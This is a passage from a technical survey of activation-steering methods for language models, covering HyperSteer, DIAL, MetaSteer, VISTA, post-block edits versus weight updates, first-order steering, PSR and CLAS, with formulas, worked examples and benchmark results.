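HyperSteer needs less compute per concept as the number of concepts grows. ReFT-r1 trains each concept from scratch, which takes about the same compute each time. HyperSteer shares its weights across concepts, and Sun and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell as they added training concepts. The total is still large. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces a smaller alternative, lists about 9.2 billion trainable parameters and 102 GPU-hours for HyperSteer on the 9B model. The training time works out to about 23 GPU-seconds for each of 16,000 concepts, but the total is harder to justify for someone who needs only three concepts than for someone who needs thousands.

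### DIAL: a new edit for every token, with an adjustable level

HyperSteer is trained on finished answers that either contain the concept or don't. It sees no examples of intermediate strength, so turning down the vector afterwards is guesswork. DIAL gets such examples from the frozen model itself, using classifier-free guidance.

The frozen model predicts the next token twice, once from the request alone and once from the request with the instruction. Guidance combines the two predictions as

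(probability without the instruction)^(1−α) × (probability with the instruction)^α,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Suppose that the model is choosing between a plain word and a Shakespearean one, and that an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the second word's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Guidance gives it a probability of 0.33 at α = 0.5 and 0.8 at α = 2.

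Guidance controls the level well but runs the model twice for every token. DIAL trains an adapter, with 20.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-9B, to produce the same predictions in one run. During training, the steered model writes an answer at a random level between 0.5 and 2, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the guided ones at each token. Training requires only requests and instructions, without example answers or a judge.

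At every token, the adapter's attention starts from the current hidden state and looks up information in the states for the instruction and in the last 16 edited states. From this it computes a direction u of length one, a threshold τ and a weight λ between 0 and 1. The threshold and the weight also depend on the chosen level. The edit has two steps:

1. If u·h is below τ, move h along u until it reaches τ. Otherwise leave h unchanged.
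2. Rescale the result. With λ = 1 it keeps its new length, with λ = 0 it returns to the original length, and values in between mix the two.

For h = (0,3), u = (1,0) and τ = 4, the first step gives (4,3), which has length 5. With λ = 0, the second step shrinks this to (2.4,1.8), restoring the original length of 3. DIAL does not change the state (5,3), which is already past the threshold. The edit contains a gate like the ReLU gate in the medical example, but the adapter sets a new direction and threshold for each token.

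The table gives the AxBench scores that *DIAL* reports for Gemma-2-9B. HyperSteer was trained on the standard concepts and used its own set of new ones, while DIAL was trained on neither set.

| Method | Standard concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.049 | 1.060 |
| HyperSteer | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| DIAL, level 1 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| DIAL, level 2 | 1.059 | 1.036 |
| Guidance, level 2 | – | 1.115 |
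| Prompting and DIAL, level 1 | 1.198 | 1.218 |

At level 2, DIAL roughly equalled prompting on concepts it had never seen, where HyperSteer had scored well below prompting. DIAL used the same level for all concepts. Methods with a separate edit for each concept scored lower, even though their strength could be set for each concept individually. The RePS vector scored 0.892, and S-PSR, which learns a strength for each token (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026), scored 0.900.

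The adapter was trained to match a prompted model at level 1, but it scored 0.757 instead of 1.049. The levels are therefore better understood as a scale from weak to strong than as exact multiples of a prompt's effect. The concept score rose steadily from 0.20 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. Prompting the model to follow an instruction at a stated level did not give this smooth control.

DIAL did less well on instructions with exact requirements, such as answering in a given format or including certain words. On IFEval, a benchmark where a program checks the answers, Gemma-2-9B passed 9.6% of the prompts when it was not given the instructions, 53.8% with DIAL alone at level 2, 72.8% with the instructions in the prompt, and 76.9% with both the instructions and DIAL at level 1. A hidden-state edit seems to convey a style or topic more easily than a precise specification, and here DIAL was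 mainly useful as a supplement to the prompt.

### MetaSteer: an adapter that reads the concept from the prompt

MetaSteer uses a single low-rank adapter (LoRA) for every concept, without a hypernetwork. Jafari and colleagues trained the adapter on preference pairs from thousands of concepts together. It modifies the query, key, value and output weight matrices in each attention layer, so it changes activations only indirectly.

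The adapter's edit is conditioned on the text itself. The adapter changes how strongly token i attends to token j by an amount proportional to zᵢMzⱼᵀ, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the tokens' states and M is a fixed matrix made from the old weights and the adapter. Because the change depends on both states, a token that attends to the description of a concept gets a different shift from one that attends to something else.

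Jafari and colleagues compared the adapter with prompting on concepts outside its training data:

| Model | Prompting | MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they are the harmonic mean of the three average scores, while the usual AxBench score is the average of each answer's harmonic mean. If half of a method's answers are perfect and the other half are perfect except that they omit the concept, the three averages are 1, 2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.5. Scoring each answer first gives 2 for one half and 0 for the other, for an average of 1.0. Averaging first never gives a lower score than scoring each answer first, which may explain why prompting scores 1.24 here on Gemma-2-9B and 1.075 in the original benchmark.

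MetaSteer's lead over prompting in this table is still valid, but the two are not really alternatives, because MetaSteer's adapter needs the concept in its context. The experiment therefore compares a model trained to act on such descriptions with one that isn't. The closest equivalent to MetaSteer is prompting combined with DIAL, which also beat prompting alone. On the smallest Gemma model, the combination nearly doubled concept expression, from 0.74 to 1.42, but lowered the score for following the request from 1.77 to 1.47.

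Jafari and colleagues also used the adapter to examine when a constant vector would have been enough. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift in the hidden states under MetaSteer with the difference in means for the same concept. The two were most alike for changes that affect a whole text in the same way, such as switching language or output format. They differed more for concepts such as how to frame an argument, where the right change depends on what the text has already covered. The comparison tested only the difference in means, so another constant vector might have matched better.

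### VISTA: an edit computed from a person's survey answers

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with information about a user. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer value questions as that user would, without needing the user's earlier answers in every prompt.

VISTA encodes a person's survey answers as a profile of 32 numbers. A hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters, far smaller than HyperSteer's, turns the profile into a unit-length steering vector. VISTA adds this vector to every token's hidden state at layer 10. Each person gets their own vector, which stays the same for every question. For written answers, a larger hypernetwork instead produces 16 artificial tokens that go in front of the prompt.

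The main baseline was the same model with all of the person's answers in its prompt. On the World Values Survey, where each person had answered about 130 questions, VISTA's accuracy on held-out answers was 2.6 percentage points higher than the baseline's. The difference was almost ten points on simulated food preferences, and the two methods were about equal on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world.

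To find out how much of this came from knowing the individual, Xu and colleagues gave the model another person's profile and measured how much accuracy it lost. VISTA lost about five times as much accuracy as the prompted model on food preferences, and about twice as much on PrimeX. On the World Values Survey, both lost the same amount, so VISTA's lead there probably came from fitting the population as a whole better, rather than each person.

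The profile also reduces the number of questions needed. After each answer, VISTA estimates which remaining question would reveal most about the answers it has to predict, and stops when the expected benefit is small. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from the full questionnaire.

When prompted with a person's beliefs, the model recited them in 78% of its written answers on PrimeX, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. But information about the person improved VISTA's agreement with their real opinions by only 1.2 points. VISTA's steering also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 3.7 points on PrimeX questions where the person agreed with the majority, because the vector sometimes moved the model away from an answer that was already right.

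## What edits can express compared with weight updates, 2025–2026

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (March 2026), Adila, Cooper and colleagues compared the formulas for weight updates and activation edits to determine which weight changes an edit can reproduce, and where in the layer it must act to do so. Benchmark scores can't establish what a method can do in principle, because a poor score may come from the training or the settings.

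### Before or after the feedforward part

In symbols, a simple feedforward part computes W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is its nonlinear function. Fine-tuning adds ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ to the two matrices. If these changes are small enough to ignore their products, the output changes by

W₂D(ΔW₁h) + ΔW₂φ(W₁h),

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of φ for each neuron. An edit that turns h into h + Δh *before* the feedforward part changes the output by

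W₂D(W₁Δh).

This has the same form as the first term and equals it if W₁Δh = ΔW₁h. It has no counterpart to the second term, which comes from the change to the output matrix W₂. An edit made *after* the feedforward part can add that term directly. The paper derives the same result for the gated feedforward parts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

If h = (2,0) and a single neuron reads the first entry, the neuron's value is 2. W₂ multiplies this value by (3,0), so the output is (6,0).

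- Raising the neuron's input weight from 1 to 1.1 gives (6.6,0). Changing h to (2.2,0) does the same.
- Changing W₂ to (3,0.5) gives (6,1). No change to h can do this, because the original W₂ never writes to the second entry. Adding (0,1) afterwards can.

Real feedforward parts have more neurons than h has entries, so the output of W₂ can usually point in any direction. For any one token, some Δh can therefore usually produce the right output, including the part due to ΔW₂. But the right Δh depends on the slopes in D, which differ between tokens, and a simple map from h to Δh may not produce the right edit for every token. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Adila and Cooper, 2025), an earlier blog post on this work, also stresses that the match has to hold for every token. An early edit is therefore at a disadvantage, but a match is still possible under these formulas.

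The comparison also becomes less accurate as the weight changes grow. If fine-tuning raises both weights in the example by 10%, the first entry becomes 7.26, but the approximation gives 7.2. If it doubles both, the first entry becomes 24, but the approximation gives 18.

### The oracle and the skip connection

To study edits without training them, the researchers defined an "oracle" edit as the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's. Adding it to the base state gives the fine-tuned state exactly. The oracle is useless as a method because it requires the fine-tuned model, but it provides a target for other edits to approximate.

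An edit can be added before or after the feedforward output joins the residual stream. In a Llama model answering Winogrande questions, feedforward outputs had 40–70% of the magnitude of the full layer output, depending on the layer. The researchers concluded that an edit should be added afterward, so that it acts on the whole residual stream, and they call this a post-block edit.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they measure the size of the outputs, not how much fine-tuning changes them. They also needn't add up to 100. For example, the vectors (3,0) and (0,4) add up to (3,4), which has length 5, so their lengths are 60% and 80% of the length of their sum.

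Adding a given vector just before the sum also has the same effect as adding it just after. According to the paper's appendix, the two positions differ only in the information available to a computed edit. An edit on the feedforward output is computed from that output alone, while a post-block edit also uses what came through the skip connection. If W₂ were zero, the feedforward output would always be zero, so an edit computed from it could only add a constant vector, but a post-block edit could still vary with the input.

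### What a post-block edit can copy

Reading the sum has a drawback too, because the edit can't always tell the two contributions apart. The paper's main theorem gives the size of this loss for linear edits. Let X hold the feedforward outputs for a set of tokens, one column per token, and let Y hold the states from the skip connection. An edit on the feedforward output adds AₚX, for some matrix Aₚ. A post-block edit adds A(X + Y), and the best choice of A leaves an error of

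min ‖A(X + Y) − AₚX‖² / ‖AₚX‖² = Σᵢ wᵢ sin²θᵢ.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The wanted edit AₚX consists of several patterns across the tokens, and wᵢ is the share of its squared size in pattern i. θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the closest one that a linear function of X + Y can produce. The right-hand side is the share of the wanted edit's squared size that a linear regression on the layer's output fails to predict.

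Suppose d = 1 and there are two tokens. Their feedforward outputs are 1 and −1, and the skip connection contributes 1 to each, so the layer outputs are 2 and 0. The wanted edit adds 1 and −1. A post-block edit adds a times the layer output, for some number a, so it adds 2a and 0. The best choice is a = ½, which is right for the first token but adds 0 instead of −1 to the second. The ratio of the squared error to the wanted edit's squared size is ½, which equals sin² 45°, where 45° is the angle between (1, −1) and (2, 0).

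The theorem shows when post-block edits can replace edits on the feedforward output, and the replacement never needs a higher rank. It doesn't show that post-block edits are always better. The researchers expect the error to be small when the skip connection contributes little, but their 40–70% figure suggests that it often contributes a lot. The error can still be small if both contributions vary similarly across tokens. The theorem also treats one layer at a time, whereas trained edits can compensate for each other across layers.

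### A function that needs both kinds of change

Weight updates and edits may also differ in what they can do. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a layer turns a number x into (x + ReLU(x), 0).

- Retraining the output matrix gives (x + α₁ReLU(x), α₂ReLU(x)). The plain x always keeps its weight of 1.
- A linear post-block edit gives (β₁(x + ReLU(x)), β₂(x + ReLU(x))). It has to scale both terms together.
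- Doing both can give (γ₁x + γ₂ReLU(x), 0), with the two weights chosen separately.

Suppose the first entry should become |x|, which equals 2ReLU(x) − x. Retraining the output matrix alone fails because ReLU(x) is zero at x = −3, so the entry stays at −3 whatever α₁ is. The edit alone also fails, because it would need β₁ = ½ to turn 6 into 3 at x = 3 but β₁ = −1 to turn −3 into 3 at x = −3. Combining them works if retraining sets α₁ to −2 and the edit multiplies the result by −1. This gives −(3 − 6) = 3 at x = 3 and −(−3) = 3 at x = −3.

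The general version says that joint training can reach almost any linear combination of the inputs and the neurons' values. The exceptions are cases where the matrix multiplying the inputs is not invertible. (The published proof inverts the wrong matrix at this step, but the conclusion holds.)

This assumes that training can't change the neurons themselves. If it can, fine-tuning alone can turn ReLU(x) into ReLU(−x), and x + 2ReLU(−x) = |x|. The example therefore shows a limit of changing only the output matrix, not of full fine-tuning.

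Training a LoRA and a post-block edit together barely beat training either one alone. Both start by correcting the same errors, so they learn nearly the same directions. Removing the part of the edit's output that the LoRA could also write prevented this overlap. If the LoRA writes along (1,0), an edit direction of (3,4) becomes (0,4).

### Accuracy on six tasks

The researchers trained post-block edits at every layer of four models. The tasks were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), Winogrande, ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K, AQuA (algebra problems) and ListOps (nested list calculations). For three of the models, the table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from full fine-tuning.

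| Edit or update | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-block, constant vector | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Post-block, rank 1 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Post-block, rank 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| LoReFT, rank 8 | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |

The rank-8 edits' average scores came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA trained roughly ten times as many and did better only on Qwen3-4B. Differences on individual benchmarks were larger. On Llama-3.2-1B, the edits were 2.0 points worse than fine-tuning on BoolQ and 1.9 points better on Winogrande. The researchers ran full fine-tuning only once, so a gap of 0.2 points means little.

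The position of the edit does not easily explain the large lead over LoReFT. The blog post describes ReFT as editing the feedforward output, but according to the paper it edits the residual stream, as post-block edits do. The LoReFT baseline also edited only prompt tokens, which had already lowered scores in Lanpouthakoun and colleagues' comparison. In an instruction-following test on Llama-3.1-8B, rank-16 ReFT at all layers won 10.96% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and the linear post-block edit won 11.00%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point.

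The paper reports that joint training gained up to 3.8 points, which matches the gap on BoolQ with Llama-3.2-1B, where joint training scored 88.5 and a rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4. So far, the extra expressive power has made little difference to accuracy. Across three models and three tasks, joint training beat this larger LoRA in five cases, tied in one and lost in three, and its biggest win was 0.6 points. Separating the directions did help, improving on plain joint training in seven of the nine cases.

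### Which weight updates act like steering vectors

At rank 1, LoRA adds b(a·z) to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. So b is a steering vector whose strength, a·z, depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends this interpretation to higher ranks, where LoRA adds several directions, each with its own strength computed from the input.

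The effect on the residual stream depends on which matrix LoRA changes. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* works this out for linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights. The attention output for a token is then

Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) W_O W_V zⱼ,

where q is the token's query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices.

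Adding the rank-one matrix baᵀ to W_V shifts the stream by W_O b times the scalar Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)(a·zⱼ). The input affects this scalar but not the direction W_O b. Similarly, adding a rank-one matrix baᵀ to W_O shifts the stream only along b.

Adding baᵀ to the key matrix instead changes how strongly the token attends to each other token. The shift becomes

(q·b) Σⱼ (a·zⱼ) W_O W_V zⱼ,

which is a mixture of the vectors that the other tokens contribute. If two of those vectors are (1,0) and (0,1), more attention to the first moves the state along the first axis, and more attention to the second moves it along the second. The direction now depends on the context, which is why Jafari and colleagues' adapter can give different tokens different shifts although its weights are fixed.

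In experiments, the value and output updates produced shifts along exactly one direction. The query and key updates produced more varied shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the combined effect was not the sum of the two groups' separate effects.

The result for value matrices doesn't fully depend on linear attention, which is a strong assumption. In a single attention head with softmax, the update still adds multiples of W_O b, but with different coefficients. With several heads, a value update can produce one direction per head, and later layers can change the direction of the shift further.

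*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence from ordinary language models. The researchers recorded the vectors that trained LoRA adapters added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, nearly all pairs of these vectors pointed in almost the same or almost opposite directions.

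Edits can also be rewritten as weight updates. If an affine edit changes a linear layer's output from y to y + My + c, replacing the layer's weight matrix W with (I + M)W and adding a bias c gives the same result. *WAQS* (2026) relies on its edit being affine to fold an input-dependent edit into the weights, which avoids any extra overhead at run time. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves that edits are a restricted kind of LoRA update to later matrices, but its proof assumes that the network is locally linear and has no residual connections.

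### Turning a weight update into a fixed vector

If a LoRA acts much like a steering vector, it should be possible to extract that vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a LoRA for the wanted behaviour.
2. Multiply the LoRA by a strength s and compute how fast the hidden state at a chosen layer changes as s rises from zero.
3. Average this rate of change over many prompts to get a vector v.
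4. Remove the LoRA and add sv to the hidden states instead.

Their main aim was to combine behaviours, which they do by adding the vectors.

The method makes two approximations. Step 2 assumes that the hidden state changes linearly with s. If an entry actually changes by s + ½s², the approximation is nearly right at s = 0.1 (0.1 instead of 0.105), but at s = 1 it gives 1 instead of 1.5. Step 3 replaces a different rate for each prompt with one average. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors, which shrink as the second derivatives of the hidden state shrink. They also developed HeRD-Merging, which combines LoRAs in a way meant to keep these derivatives small.

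The tests covered three behaviours (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and all their combinations. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a classifier found the requested behaviours. The last column gives results for the combined LoRAs before translation into vectors.

| Model | Best older steering method | First-order, one layer | First-order, all layers | Combined LoRAs |
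|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

Averaged over the models, the one-layer vectors scored 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best single competitor, Linear-AcT, a transport map that treats each neuron separately. Nearly all of this lead came from Qwen. On the other two models, translating the LoRAs into vectors lost about half of their effect, even with vectors at every layer. This may be because the translation uses a slope measured at s = 0, while the LoRAs run at s = 1, too far away for the slope to be a reliable guide.

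These losses could mean that the behaviours need input-dependent shifts, or just that the average slope is a poor choice of vector. A study of image generators supports the second explanation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as writing requested words in a picture, and tried to reproduce the improvement by adding vectors to the layer outputs of the original model. The vectors varied with the stage of generation but were the same for every prompt and image.

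Vectors made by averaging the activation changes recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain in reward on six image models. Vectors trained to match the improved model's outputs recovered 90.0% to 96.3%. For writing words, the averaged vectors recovered 21.5% and the trained vectors 94.4%. The vectors are constant and contain no information about which words to write, so the frozen model must still get these from the prompt.

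The result may not carry over to language models, or to training that teaches something new rather than strengthening an existing ability. But it shows that a weight update can shift every input differently even though most of its benefit doesn't depend on those differences.

### When a good fixed vector is cheap to find

A fixed vector can also fail because the layer or strength is wrong. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this is the more common problem. Their "rank-1 steering" means adding a fixed vector, not a rank-1 edit computed from h. They searched for the layer and strength with the best score for concept expression and answer quality, using 20 concepts and three models.

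A simple comparison of hidden states narrowed the search for layers to steer. For each of 500 pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, it measured the difference in hidden states at the end of the prompt. Layers where these differences pointed in similar directions tended to be good places to steer. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences aligned best cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

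For the concepts that remained difficult, the direction often depended on the question. Suppose a concept corresponds to (1,0) for one question and (0,1) for another. The average of these directions is at 45° to both. Robertson and colleagues measure this variation with "granularity", the average similarity of directions within the same question divided by the average similarity over all pairs. Granularity is close to 1 when one direction fits every question, and rises as the directions for different questions spread out.

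Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and took longer to search (0.44), though granularity explains only about a fifth of the variation in either. Robertson and colleagues suggest input-dependent edits for such concepts but did not test any. Their results are a reason to tune fixed vectors properly before replacing them, but do not show how much input-dependent edits would add.

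### What rank limits and what a nonlinearity adds

The rank an edit needs depends on how many independent directions its changes span, not on how complicated the task seems. Reversing a two-dimensional state, from h to −h, requires the change Δ = −2h, which has rank two as a linear map of h. A rank-one edit can reverse the state along one axis but must leave another direction unchanged. Swapping the two entries of (a, b) needs only rank one, because the change (b − a, a − b) always lies along (1, −1).

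A rank limit can also apply to a whole task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies vectors that replace the worked examples in a prompt. In linear attention, such a vector acts like a single example that pairs an input u with an answer w. The model's prediction for a new input x is then proportional to w(u·x), so every answer lies along w. A single vector therefore can't represent a task that sends (1,0) to (0,1) and (0,1) to (1,0). On tasks designed to need more than rank one, real language models with one such vector got only about half the answers right, and adding several vectors to prompts with examples helped. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves a related limit. Task vectors that span only a few dimensions can't accurately produce a family of predictions that varies in many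 more dimensions if the later layers respond smoothly to them.

A higher rank doesn't always help in practice. In Adila, Cooper and colleagues' tests, increasing the rank from 1 to 8 improved the average on all three models in the table. But in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the same increase raised ReFT's average accuracy from 76.8% to 80.1% in one setting and lowered it from 84.9% to 64.2% in another. A higher rank allows every edit that a lower rank does, so the drop must come from training.

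The evidence on nonlinear edits is also mixed. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle's vectors lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, which suggests that a low-rank edit could copy them. Yet the best linear map from hidden states to these vectors matched the fine-tuned model's output probabilities no better than ReFT did. A map into a small subspace can still be nonlinear, like the gate in the medical example, which moved states along a single line.

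Edits trained directly on the task don't have to match the oracle, since different hidden states can lead to the same answer. This may be why linear edits did so well. On Winogrande, adding a nonlinearity made little difference for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at any rank tested. In the instruction-following test, the nonlinear edit won 11.34% of comparisons and the linear edit won 11.00%, a difference within the margin of error.

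These tests measured accuracy on the task each edit was trained for, where nearly every input needs the edit. A nonlinearity helps more when some inputs should stay unchanged, and accuracy on a single task can't measure that benefit.

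## One direction with a learned strength for each token, 2026

### What an instruction does to each token

An instruction in the prompt changes the hidden states of the answer, because the answer's tokens attend to it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measured these changes to find out what a steering method would have to imitate. The measurement takes three steps:

1. Give the model a question with an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and save its answer and the hidden state of every answer token.
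2. Run the model on the same question and answer without the instruction, and save the states again.
3. Subtract the second set of states from the first.

Both runs process the same answer, so any difference in a token's state comes from the instruction. Suppose one token has the state (5,3) with the instruction and (2,3) without it, and another has (2.1,4) with it and (2,4) without it. The instruction changes the first token's state by (3,0) and the second's by only (0.1,0).

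In Llama-3.2-3B, the shifts caused by a flattery instruction were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. They were very small at many other tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

### Deriving the PSR edit

PSR (prompt steering replacement) is a simple formula for imitating these shifts. It rests on two assumptions:

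- All the shifts lie along one direction z, so the shift at token i is cᵢz for some number cᵢ.
- The size of cᵢ is a function of the token's hidden state before the shift.

A steering vector also needs the first assumption, but it replaces the second with a stricter one, that every token has the same cᵢ. The measurements contradict this. The second assumption is plausible because a token's query, which the model computes from h, helps determine how much the token takes in from the instruction. A learned vector w can stand in for the instruction's keys, which gives

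h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·z.

With w = (0,1), b = −2, z = (1,0) and α = 1, the edit has strength 3 at the state (2,5) and changes it to (5,5). At (2,1) the strength is 0, so the state stays the same. This is the ReLU gate from the medical example, except that training finds the direction to read, the threshold and the direction to write. An edit has 2d + 1 parameters per layer. During training, α is a judge's score for how strongly the example answer shows the behaviour, and after training the user sets α.

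### One layer or all layers

The single-layer version, S-PSR, can fully replace an instruction only if later layers need no further information from it. A-PSR makes a separate edit in every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte trained both versions in two ways. Activation matching minimises the squared difference between the edited hidden states and those produced with the prompt, in the edited layer and all later layers. Likelihood training uses the ordinary next-token loss on the prompted answer and does not constrain the hidden states. When the model wrote its own training answers, they discarded most of the failed answers, so an edit could in principle become more reliable than the prompt it imitates.

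The tests used three benchmarks. Persona Vectors measures how strongly answers show an evil, flattering or hallucinating character, on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores below are averaged over three models, with the edits tuned so that answers are as coherent as the prompted model's. The IFEval column gives the percentage of formatting instructions followed, averaged over four models. The AxBench scores are for the layer-20 concepts.

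| Edit | Training | Persona Vectors | IFEval | AxBench 2B | AxBench 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer | Likelihood | 46.2 | 13.7 | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Constant, one layer | Matching | 52.1 | 11.1 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| S-PSR | Likelihood | 52.2 | 61.6 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| S-PSR | Matching | 67.5 | 34.5 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant, all layers | Likelihood | 81.7 | 54.6 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
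| Constant, all layers | Matching | 90.2 | 22.0 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| A-PSR | Likelihood | 80.8 | 67.7 | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| A-PSR | Matching | 90.9 | 58.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | – | 86.3 | 71.7 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On Persona Vectors, computing the strength for each token added 15 points to a single-layer edit trained by matching. Using constant vectors in every layer added 38 points, and computing their strengths for each token then added less than one more point. On AxBench with the 9B model, S-PSR and a constant vector scored the same when both used activation matching, so S-PSR's good result there comes from the training target rather than the per-token strength.

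Constant vectors may do so well because the model itself makes their effect uneven. Heyman and Vandeputte compared edited and prompted states layer by layer. Compared with no edit, a single-layer edit left the states further from the prompted ones at the edited layer but closer in later layers. Constant vectors in all layers also brought the states close to the prompted ones. From layer 10 onwards, A-PSR trained by matching produced states closer to the prompted ones than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

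A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, though they followed the request less closely.

### Where one direction is not enough

Computing a strength for each token made the largest difference on IFEval. Without any instruction or edit, the models met the formatting requirements 10.2% of the time. A constant vector in one layer barely improved on this, while S-PSR trained on likelihood reached 61.6%. Many formatting rules concern only a few tokens, such as an opening quotation mark, so applying the same edit to every token is a poor way to enforce them.

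On IFEval, PSR's matching loss hardly fell during training for several types of instruction, which suggests that the real shifts do not lie along a single direction. Likelihood training did better because it can use any change that produces the right text. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest low-rank edits as the next step.

Five of the twelve instruction types also contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write. An edit trained on "include sections" in general cannot represent that number. Without these five types, A-PSR trained on likelihood beat prompting on three of the four models, but on Gemma-2-9B it still scored 78.1% against 85.4% for prompting. The method worked best when combined with the instruction. Adding S-PSR to the prompt raised the average over all twelve types from 71.7% to 87.9%, but made the text slightly less coherent.

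### CLAS: a direction from a probe

PSR learns its direction and its strength together. CLAS (contextual linear activation steering), from *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* by Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, fixes the direction first and then learns only the strength:

h + (c·[h,1])v.

Here [h,1] is the hidden state with a 1 added at the end, so the last entry of c adds a constant to the strength and the other entries make the strength vary with h. With c = (0,1,−2), the state (2,5) has strength 3, as in the PSR example, but (2,1) has strength −1. Because CLAS has no ReLU, the strength can be negative, which pushes the token away from the behaviour.

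The direction v comes from a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states. For most tasks, Hsu and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of them with the wanted concept. Their preferred probe, the recursive feature machine, fits a nonlinear predictor, finds the directions in which the predictor's output changes fastest, weights them more heavily, and fits again. The dominant direction becomes v. CLAS repeats this for every layer, then trains c with the next-token loss on ten prompts and answers, using ten more to decide when to stop. Training took under three minutes on Qwen2.5-7B, while a search over fixed strengths took an hour because it had to generate and grade text at every setting.

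In ReFT's terms, CLAS is a rank-1 DiReFT edit with a frozen writing direction. Rank-1 DiReFT can represent every CLAS edit, so CLAS can outperform it only by being easier to fit.

### Eleven tasks with ten examples each

Each of the eleven tasks requires a behaviour that the prompt leaves out or forbids. For example, the model must reason step by step when told to give only the final number, answer in C++ when no language is named, or translate a quotation into both Chinese and French when told only to translate it. Other tasks include refusing toxic requests, answering harmful ones, and turning a negative film review into a positive one. The table gives the average score on 50 test prompts per task. All methods edited every token, and the first three used the same directions.

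| Edit or update | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| Logistic gate | 49.0 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| CLAS | 58.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 56.8 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 69.8 |

CLAS beat a fixed strength by 8 to 21 points, and the results were similar when a difference in means replaced the probe. The benefit depended on the task. CLAS averaged 76% on step-by-step arithmetic, compared with 42% for a fixed strength. The two were nearly equal on positive reviews, and the fixed strength was better by almost five points on needlessly elaborate vocabulary. Tone and vocabulary affect all parts of a text in much the same way, so a fixed strength suits them.

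CLAS differs from a fixed strength found by search in both its training and its formula. To separate the two effects, Hsu and colleagues also trained a fixed strength for each layer with CLAS's loss. It scored 23 to 37 points below CLAS. This is good evidence that making the strength depend on the hidden state h matters, although a fixed strength found by search did better than the trained one.

The logistic gate performed only slightly better than a fixed steering strength. It learns to detect which inputs need steering, and almost every input in these tests needed it. CLAS uses the effect of steering on the answer to learn how strongly to steer.

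### Do small data and rank 1 favour CLAS?

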